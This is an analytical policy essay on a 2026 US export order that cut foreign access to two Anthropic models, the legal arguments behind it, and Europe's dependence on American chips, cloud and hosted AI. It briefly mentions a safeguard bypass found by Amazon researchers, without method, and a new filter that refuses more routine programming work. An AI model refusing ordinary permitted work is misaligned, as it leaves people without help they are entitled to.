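### Was the security concern serious?

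Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had a general concern that hostile users might reach the powerful cyber capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, but the letter gave no details.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the technique was narrow, exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and produced results that other available models could match. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

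Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's earlier warnings had made the order easier to defend. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually convince a government that it is one. A short halt for testing is more reasonable for a model whose developer has called its unrestricted form too dangerous to sell than for an ordinary chatbot.

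The nationality test is harder to defend. If a flaw lets people misuse a model, an American criminal can exploit it as easily as a Romanian one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a guest commentary, considered it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do so. The United States has no general AI law that lets an agency recall a model, but export law let Commerce act in an evening.

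Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The motive matters to Europeans choosing a supplier, because a feud with one company would put only that company's customers at risk. But two weeks later the administration also held back an OpenAI model, so the feud can't be the whole explanation.

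### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The approved partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Spanish engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a Spanish power company could not.

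The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

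Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. Before it broadly releases a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around those safeguards and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised staff and significant computing power for joint research, and offered to work on a common testing standard for the industry. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the order added.

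The company also trained a new filter that blocks, in more than 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, so programmers in Europe got back a model that refused somewhat more routine work. None of the published commitments gives foreign customers notice before another cutoff or a way to appeal one.

### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which formally imposed a license requirement rather than a ban. Anthropic could have applied for licenses, but it had 90 minutes to act, and Fable 5 was already in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

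The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

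Both provisions presuppose that there is a controlled item and that someone is exporting it. Lutnick's letter took a new position on each point.

The 2025 control on model weights would not have restricted remote use, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights. Commerce therefore had to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other product, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no such product. Software is also subject to the EAR, so Commerce could perhaps argue that a model is software, but it would still have to show that using software on someone else's server is an export.

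**Remote access as an export.** BIS had said in its advisory opinions on hosted software that remote access was not an export. The 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies across the industry relied on them.

The Remote Access Security Act is also good evidence against Lutnick's position. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt. BIS's November 2026 rule also fits better with the older view that remote use is not an export. If it were, BIS could have regulated the rental of computing power directly instead of regulating the chips used to provide it.

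Lutnick had a stronger case for restricting some of Anthropic's staff. If foreign engineers there could see the model's code, a restriction on them at least resembled the established rule on deemed exports. That comparison did not extend to users, such as a lawyer in Lisbon who asked Fable 5 to summarize a contract, because they did not see the code.

Mayer Brown also questions the use of the military intelligence provision. It thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that a list of countries would not have worked because a Russian agency can easily open an account in Portugal, but that argument would apply equally to almost any online service.

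The scope of the precedent depends on how Commerce interprets the letter. On a broad reading, any company that sells AI over the internet might need licenses for its foreign users and for foreign employees who maintain its systems. On a narrow reading, BIS only wanted to control models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under a temporary classification number, so that every developer would know which models caused concern. In November BIS instead deleted the only published control on model weights without replacing it, so European customers can't look up whether a model they use might be restricted next.

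### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, an American legal software company called Legion LegalTech that has staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signaled it would seek an injunction against enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion argues that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to building and running its platform, and that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The legal argument looks stronger than the claim that Fable 5 was integral to the platform. The model had been on general sale for only three days, so Legion had little time to build a platform around it unless it had tested the model earlier.

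No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so it had already done most of what a judge could have ordered. Courts usually dismiss such cases as moot, but they sometimes continue if the government's action ended too soon for anyone to obtain a judgment and the government could easily repeat it. Legion might make that argument. Anthropic, which had the strongest interest in a ruling, chose not to ask for one. Without a ruling, Lutnick's two new claims remain untested, and Commerce can make them again.

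### What stopped in Europe

European customers lost both new models but could still use Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best generally available model until June 9. Their access to other American suppliers' models did not change. AI Frontiers considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5.

| Model | Access in Europe, June 12–30 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
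| Fable 5 | None | Back from July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | None | American organizations first, the EU's cybersecurity agency by September |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | Normal | No change |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Normal | No change |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, previewed June 26 | Only customers with US government approval | Approval for a broad launch on July 8 |
| Open-weight models | Normal | No change |

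Reports conflict on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos before the order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed it among the organizations that lost access. But Anthropic had only offered access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on May 29, and an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure. The order therefore interrupted talks about access that ENISA did not yet have. NATO, which The Next Web also listed, may have lost more.

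Nobody appears to have measured Europe's losses. AI Frontiers expected them to be modest, since most European companies don't need the strongest model for their daily work and few public services or critical systems depended on leading American models. Fable 5's short time on sale supports this, because a company that had used it for three days could usually go back to the model it had used the week before. The order would have caused far greater losses if it had also covered Opus 4.8, or if Commerce had sent it a year after Fable 5's release, when customers had adapted their software to the model.

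Cyber defense was the main exception. A bank or power company that can search its systems with Mythos may find weaknesses before an attacker does, and AI Frontiers did not think other models could fully replace it for this work. A delay in repairing software causes harm only if someone exploits the flaw in the meantime, so even the affected organizations might struggle to estimate the cost.

### What European governments said

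Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on Sunday, June 14, acknowledging that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. The Commission added that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Newman (2026) reports in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk the next day. She had used the same phrase against the chip caps in January 2025.

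The phrase suited this dispute less well, because the June order put Poles, Germans, Britons and Chinese in the same position, whereas the chip caps would have divided the single market. The Commission's better argument was that an order aimed at hostile intelligence services should have distinguished allies from adversaries.

Officials in Brussels opened talks with the White House about access. The Next Web reported that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Britain had closer intelligence ties with Washington than most EU members and had tested Mythos before any of them, so an EU government acting alone was unlikely to do better.

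AI Frontiers lists politicians who agree on little else but all demanded more European AI, including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. French leaders also called for faster support for Mistral. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Her argument has some merit for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, but much less for Mythos 5 when a vetted defender uses it.

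The order also undermined other American policies. It was in force for the last 18 days of applications to the American AI Exports Program. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that using export controls to enforce technology policy would have "downstream consequences". Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compared the damage to that done by Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance, because in both cases the United States had treated allies as adversaries. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

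European governments kept working with Washington despite the order. The EU joined Pax Silica while it was still in force. On July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Regnier insisted that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design such controls rather than have them imposed. Allies were still worried at the time of July's NATO summit in Ankara, where Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to reassure them that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s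 Ankara summit*.

### From an order to a quiet approval process

On June 2, ten days before the order cutting foreign access, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which directed national security agencies to write a classified test of models' cyber abilities. According to Sen's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the executive order's voluntary framework, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help select "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Under that order, the framework may not be read as a mandatory licensing system.

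OpenAI was the first large developer to release a model under these conditions after the June 12 letter. On June 26, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. The company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Twelve days later the administration agreed to a broad launch.

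The government needed no export order this time, and the limit was not based on nationality, so an American start-up outside the approved group waited as long as a Dutch one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. A developer that expects an overnight export order if it refuses has good reason to accept a two-week delay.

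In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun to decide which companies and organizations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since the government can control who gets early access without formally approving the release.

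The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that month that companies that wanted to become trusted partners did not know the criteria. The text was still secret in mid-October, and one of the unanswered questions in Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

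Europe therefore has no published procedure for getting early access to an American model. A German company can't find out whether it is eligible to be a trusted partner, and the Commission can't tell whether the developer or the US government is causing a delay. The Commerce Department also keeps the power to withdraw access after release, as Axios noted when the June controls ended.

### Who in Europe can use the most restricted models

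ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September 10, about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos and more than three months after it offered the agency access. The export controls account for only 18 days of that wait. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners after June 30, and it had spent months negotiating the nature and scope of ENISA's access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Nobody has said how much of the delay each of these caused.

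OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing it within about a week. The agency had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized OpenAI model. Since the same government oversaw both companies, at least part of the difference in speed probably came from the companies themselves.

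ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defense, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute did not have it either, according to a source quoted by Techzine. By then, Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations, including NATO. Anthropic had planned to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, but there is no public count of the European companies among them. Companies outside the program can buy Fable 5.

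The EU also gained some leverage on August 2, when the Commission received powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Commission had said in May that it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It has not said whether this threat influenced Anthropic. The powers would be awkward to use against a model under US export controls, because the developer might be unable to obey both governments and could respond by keeping the model out of Europe.

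ENISA and the Commission are now drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they intend to finish by the end of 2026. Anthropic's first offer led to weeks of talks about how Europe would protect the model, and having the platform ready could shorten future talks. Europe would still need American consent if the Commerce Department again required a license.

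## How Europe could be cut off, layer by layer

The June order stopped two hosted models, and hosted models are the layer where an American order takes effect fastest. An order against chips or cloud services would work differently, and European users would find some of what they lost harder to replace.

| | Chips | Cloud computing | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal tool | License requirement, by rule or by letter to the seller | Sanctions on a named customer, or a license requirement for the provider's chips | Is-informed letter to the developer |
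| Notice | None required. The 2025 rule gave 120 days | None required for sanctions | None required. Anthropic had about 90 minutes |
| What stops | New deliveries | Running systems if the provider closes the account, growth if it can't get chips | Running systems, within hours |
| Substitutes | Very few at the same speed | European providers, after weeks or months of moving | Other developers' models, often the same day |
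| Cost to the US | Chip sales, including the $40 billion the EU promised | Sales in a market that American companies dominate | Subscriptions, and trust in other American suppliers |

For cloud services, Washington has so far acted against individuals. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost a service after the United States sanctioned him. Sanctions are better suited to a named person or company than to all the cloud customers in an allied country. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued in June that using a model remotely is an export, and the same argument could apply to renting a server. Commerce could therefore try sending a cloud company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

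### Why a chip cap acts slowly

Installed chips keep working after a cap or ban, so the damage builds up only as Europe goes without newer ones. Suppose a German data center has 100,000 chips when the US stops all deliveries, and 5 percent of the remaining chips fail each year. A competitor elsewhere always has 100,000 of the newest chips, whose speed doubles every 1.9 years, the rate CSIS used in its study of the diffusion rule.

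| Time after the ban | Working chips in Germany | Speed of a new chip (old chip = 1) | German computing power as a share of the competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100,000 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Two years | 90,250 | 2.1 | 44% |
| Four years | 81,450 | 4.3 | 19% |

The German company would notice nothing on the first day. After four years it could still do most of the work it did at the start, but the competitor could do five times as much with the same number of chips. A site still under construction would suffer much sooner, because without chips it could run nothing even after its halls were built and connected to the grid. Europe's planned gigafactories are all in this position.

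A slow cutoff leaves time to negotiate. Companies had 120 days to comply with the diffusion rule, and a new administration dropped it within that time. A cap that takes effect slowly is also easier to keep in place, because no service visibly fails.

Users of a hosted model have no such reserve, because the developer can cut off their access by changing a setting and restore it just as quickly.

Cloud customers can lose access as fast as users of a model, but they also have data and software on the provider's machines. The European Commission describes fees for moving data out, proprietary formats and long contracts that make it hard to leave. A hospital that loses its chatbot can open an account with another developer, but if it loses the server that holds its patient records, it needs a recent copy elsewhere and software that can read it. A sudden order against a large cloud company would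 therefore probably do Europe more immediate harm than one against a chipmaker or a model developer.

### How much Europe depends on American suppliers

Europe imports more than 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato 2026). That figure is too broad to measure dependence on American AI. The Commission's June report, which accompanied its proposal for a cloud law, has narrower figures for the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. The largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

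These shares probably understate the dependence, because some European providers rely on American ones. The Commission notes that most European telecom companies that entered the cloud business did so with American partners and in effect became their resellers. A town hall that buys from its national telecom company may still lose service if the US government acts against the American partner.

Europe has a smaller share of the world's AI computing power than of its data center capacity. The EU has about 20 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to the Commission. In early December 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, put Europe's share of AI computing power at no more than 5 percent. Al Bayan's *قيود التصدير الأمريكية تشعل سباق السيادة التكنولوجية بأوروبا* (2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper, reports his estimate that Europe has 1 to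 2 gigawatts of AI capacity. Two American sites alone will have 2.4 gigawatts by the end of the year.

Nobody appears to have published the share of EU computing that runs on US-designed chips. The best evidence comes from a recent Commission purchase of "sovereign" cloud services. According to *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026), no European company could meet the purchase's strictest requirement, which was hardware with no components under non-European control. That requirement covered all hardware, not just AI chips. But since American companies design most advanced chips, and Chinese ones carry legal risks in Europe, the US-designed share for AI computing is probably close to 100 percent.

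### The case that the risk is high

Two political scientists described the general problem years before the June order. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argued that governments can use global economic networks to coerce others. Such networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few companies or systems end up with far more connections than the rest. A government can exploit this if it has legal power over those central points and domestic institutions able to use that power. The theory describes two ways to do so:

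- Through the "panopticon effect", the government collects valuable information that passes through the network.
- Through the "chokepoint effect", it denies others access to the network.

Farrell and Newman tested the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American AI seems to fit the theory too. A few companies supply most of the chips, cloud services and leading models, and US law applies to them wherever their customers are.

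The panopticon effect already exists in the cloud. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can order a provider to hand over data in criminal cases, even if the data is in Europe. A separate surveillance law lets the government demand foreigners' data for intelligence purposes. According to the European Commission, a Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect, though Farrell and Newman wrote about denying access to adversaries and this order also covered allies.

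The best reply is that the theory explains what a government can do better than how often it will do it. Each cutoff gives customers a reason to leave the network, a problem Farrell and Newman themselves raised, so a government that wants to keep its chokepoint should use it rarely. But this incentive protects Europe only if American officials think years ahead. Europe could not have replaced its suppliers in July 2026, so a second order that month would have been just as effective as the first.

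US officials also have wide discretion over both rules and letters, and no court has ruled on Lutnick's. The same discretion lets officials retreat quickly, as they did from both the chip caps and the June order, which is reassuring for a customer who can wait. But a bank lending for a data center that will open in 2029 needs to know the rules for that year, and neither retreat settled what they will be.

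The speed of the June order is another reason to rate the risk high, since customers had no time to prepare. However, most of them had used the model they lost for only three days and could go back to an older one. The loss still changed how European officials see the risk. Al Bayan reports that Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank (ECB), used it on December 4 as an example of the danger of relying on foreign suppliers. Al Bayan also cites an Infosecurity article that described Europe's sovereign cloud contracts as an emergency exit in case American services stop.

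### The case that the risk is low

American companies need European customers. Leading US technology companies earn about a quarter of their revenue in Europe, and the EU makes up a fifth of the global AI market, according to figures from ECB President Christine Lagarde in The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. Lagarde also pointed out that the largest training runs cost nearly $1 billion, while running a finished model costs comparatively little. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and loses the EU:

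- Cost per percentage point of the market, with the EU: $1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million
- Cost per percentage point, without the EU: $1 billion ÷ 80 = $12.5 million

Each of its other customers would have to pay 25 percent more toward the training cost, or its investors would lose money. GPPi also sees growing financial pressure on leading AI developers to sell in every market they can reach.

However, the government can issue orders over the objections of the companies that would lose this money, as Commerce did in June when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Officials can also restrict only the newest model and leave the rest of the business alone. GPPi thinks the United States could gain from selling unrestricted AI aggressively abroad while limiting access to the most advanced AI. The need for revenue therefore protects access to ordinary cloud services and older models better than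 access to the strongest models.

The 2025 caps never took effect, which is another reason for optimism. American companies and dozens of governments opposed them, and the administration listened. But the caps had so many opponents because the rule threatened sales in about 120 countries. If Washington required licenses for exports to one EU member state after a smuggling case, Nvidia would have much less at stake and might decide that the sales were not worth a dispute.

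The quick end of the June order suggests that officials did not want to cut off European customers for long. But Anthropic got its models back only after making commitments to the government, and Commerce gave up none of its claimed powers. In a future case, a developer might refuse similar terms or be unable to meet them.

Europe also has leverage. The best known is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's chips, so a halt to ASML's sales would eventually reduce the supply of American AI hardware. American companies would also suffer if the EU shut them out of public contracts or restricted their services. Lagarde has said Europe and the United States are "sort of hostage to each other" on AI, according to The Next Web (2026).

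Meyers, a researcher at the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, disagrees. He considers Europe's technological dependence one-sided because Europe sells too few groundbreaking technologies, so a hostile US administration has little need to consider how Europe will respond.

Meyers probably underrates ASML, but Europe would find that leverage hard to use:

- The decision would rest largely with the Dutch government, which would be risking its own most valuable company.
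- Machines already in Taiwan would keep running, and a sales ban would take years to reduce chip production. A refusal to service them would act sooner.
- Europe buys the chips that those machines make, so it would share in any shortage.
- Some components of the machines come from the United States, which could retaliate by withholding them.

An American order against a hosted model takes effect within hours, while Europe's main response, acting against ASML's customers, could take years to do damage. Threatening that response is therefore more believable as an answer to a long ban on chips than to an 18-day loss of a model. For short disputes, the anti-coercion instrument and other trade measures are more realistic, though they require agreement among member states.

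Neither side could easily become independent. Lagarde cited an estimate that building complete chip supply chains in every major region would cost more than $1 trillion upfront and raise prices by 35 to 65 percent. This gives Washington a reason to avoid a general break with Europe, but it doesn't discourage narrow orders that leave the supply chain intact.

### The gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories. The EU and its member states would contribute €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Each site would have at least 100,000 top-class AI chips. Together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing public AI centers, which are smaller.

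Most of the money is still uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that governments had committed only about €1 billion. The European Commission found that industrial electricity costs about twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that connecting a data center to the grid takes three to ten years, depending on the country. Europe therefore can't build a gigafactory as an emergency response to a cutoff.

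The sites would also be small compared with Europe's ambitions. Snabe recommends 36 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. CSIS describes data centers built for up to 130 kilowatts per rack of Nvidia chips, and such racks hold 72 chips. On those figures:

- Power per chip: 130 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.8 kilowatts
- One gigafactory: 100,000 × 1.8 ≈ 180 megawatts
- Seven gigafactories: about 1.3 gigawatts, less than 4 percent of Snabe's target

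Europe would need roughly 18 million more chips to reach the target, or fewer if cooling used much of the power. Nearly all of these chips would be American unless other suppliers appear. The faster Europe builds, the more it will depend on future deliveries, which a chip cap would stop.

The gigafactories would send much of their budget to the United States. Buying 700,000 H100s would cost $17.5 billion at about $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's estimates. That is about half of the €30 billion ($34 billion) total, and newer chips cost more. The purchases would help the EU keep its $40 billion promise and make a chip ban more expensive for American companies, but they would not make it easier for Europe to withstand one.

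The sites would help most against a cutoff of cloud services or hosted models. A European operator could rent computing power to a hospital that had lost its American provider, or to Mistral for training a model that no American company controls. This assumes the operator keeps some capacity free or can set less urgent work aside.

### Sovereign cloud rules

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on June 3, 2026, would apply mainly to public authorities. They would have to assess how badly a foreign order or foreign access to data could affect each of their activities, then choose a cloud service with a matching level of protection. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives the Commission's estimates for the four levels:

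| Level | Share of public-sector uses | Who could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | American companies, generally with services they already offer |
| 2 | 20% | Foreign companies that can show no interference by a non-EU country |
| 3 | 9% | No provider with a parent company outside the EU |
| 4 | 1% | European companies only, under the strictest rules |

The percentages are rough because they come from talks with only three public authorities. They seem to explain another Commission estimate, reported by Meyers, that the law would close 1 to 10 percent of government cloud contracts to non-EU companies. The 1 percent matches level 4 alone, and the 10 percent matches levels 3 and 4 together.

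Level 1, the basic level, requires a provider to store and process data in the EU. This does little against a cutoff, because an American company has to obey an American order wherever its servers are. A tax office using a level 1 service from Microsoft could still lose it overnight. Levels 3 and 4 give real protection against an order to close accounts, because the provider would have no American parent to receive it.

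American companies offer their own "sovereign" services, some of them through joint ventures that European partners control. Many of these services keep data in Europe and encrypt it so that the provider can't read it. Encryption protects against the panopticon effect but doesn't keep a service running. A joint venture is more useful in a cutoff if its European staff can operate the system alone. It would still need the American partner's updates, so its customers would gain months or years rather than full independence.

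It is doubtful that the law would strengthen European providers. The Commission wants them to have 30 percent of the market by 2035, but even the optimistic scenario in its own report reaches only 17 percent. The first purchases are also small. Meyers compares the Commission's €180 million purchase of sovereign cloud services with at least €10.8 billion in agreements between member states and the large American providers, sixty times as much.

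The Commission estimates that moving systems could cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030. The transfer would cost a ministry about €3.5 million a year over five years. That price is reasonable for protecting tax or defense systems but harder to justify for a museum's website, and the levels let governments treat them differently.

### Second suppliers and open models

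A company can reduce some risks without waiting for new laws. According to the European Commission, the ECB requires banks to use more than one cloud provider and to combine cloud services with systems of their own. A bank with accounts at both Amazon and Google can keep operating if an order cuts off one of them, provided it keeps recent copies of its data with both and has practiced switching. If an order covered every American provider, the bank would need a European provider or its own servers.

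Using a second American AI developer protected customers well against losing a particular model, but did less to secure their access to the newest ones. In June, a customer with accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI could replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, Washington also limited access to OpenAI's next model.

Some products have no good alternative, even for customers willing to switch. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that no platform currently matches the functions of Microsoft 365, according to Al Bayan. A government can replace a single tool such as email, as France has done with video calls, but replacing a whole office system means retraining staff and converting years of documents.

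Open-weight models give users more control because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but it still matters where the copy runs. Tech Policy Press points out that Microsoft hosts more than 1,800 models, most of them open, including some from Mistral. A customer who uses a Mistral model there depends on Microsoft for access, even if the weights are free to download elsewhere. Customers who run the model on their own machines avoid that dependence, but the developer may never publish a better version, and the machines will eventually need new chips.

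### Would a European chip factory help?

The Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 is the only large measure aimed at the bottom layer. It includes a €30 billion factory for chips with features of 3 nanometers or smaller, which are among the most advanced in production, according to H/Advisors' *Special review* (2026). The factory would protect Europe's chip supply if a war or earthquake stopped production in Taiwan.

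Making chips in Europe would not be enough to protect against an American order. An Nvidia chip made in Germany would still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. So would an advanced chip designed by a French company if the factory used essential American machines. BIS could then require a license to ship such a chip from Germany to Poland.

European governments could refuse to enforce such a requirement within the EU, and might well do so for a factory they had paid for. But BIS could respond by cutting off the factory's supply of American parts and software. To withstand that, Europe would need its own design software and production equipment, or at least large stocks of spare parts.

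| European measure | Cutoff whose damage it reduces | Cutoff that would still hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | Loss of American cloud services or hosted models | Cap, delay or ban on new chips |
| Cloud rules, level 1 | Very little | Order to the American provider |
| Cloud rules, levels 3 and 4 | Closing of public authorities' accounts | Cap or ban on new chips, which would limit growth |
| Second American supplier | Order against one company | Order against all American suppliers |
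| Open-weight model on own servers | Sudden loss of a hosted model | Ban on new chips |
| European chip factory | Chip ban, if Europe also has its own designs, software and machines | Loss of American parts and software |

### A European building with American chips

Suppose a Spanish company opens a gigafactory near Madrid in 2029. It has received 50,000 American chips and is waiting for another 50,000. It runs a Mistral model for public authorities and rents the remaining computing power to European companies. An order like the one in June would not stop the Mistral model, because no American company provides it. An order to Amazon or Microsoft would not stop the site either. The site's customers would be much better off than those who lost Fable 5.

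If BIS then required a license for chips to Spain, the first 50,000 would keep working, but half the site would be empty. The operator would still have to repay its loans, with half the computing power to sell. If Nvidia also had to stop sending software updates and replacement parts, the working half would gradually become less secure and less reliable.

BIS could also offer a license with conditions, such as reports on the site's customers or a promise not to serve certain companies. The operator could refuse, but it would probably accept because it needs the other 50,000 chips. By controlling the chips the operator has ordered, Washington could therefore influence how it uses the ones it already owns. This is the main reason European ownership and a European location remove only part of the risk.

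Moving an American developer's services into the data center would do even less to protect Europe from a cutoff. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). If Anthropic only ran its models on the servers near Madrid, it would still be an American company and would have to obey another letter. To move entirely to Europe, it would have to take its model weights out of the United States, and Commerce could try to require a license for that too.

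The operator could prepare for a chip ban by stockpiling spares. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a full site of 100,000 would lose 5,000 a year and need about 20,000 spares to stay full for four years. At the H100's estimated price, those would cost some $500 million. They would keep the site running at its original speed while the US and Europe negotiated, but they would become outdated as competitors bought faster chips.
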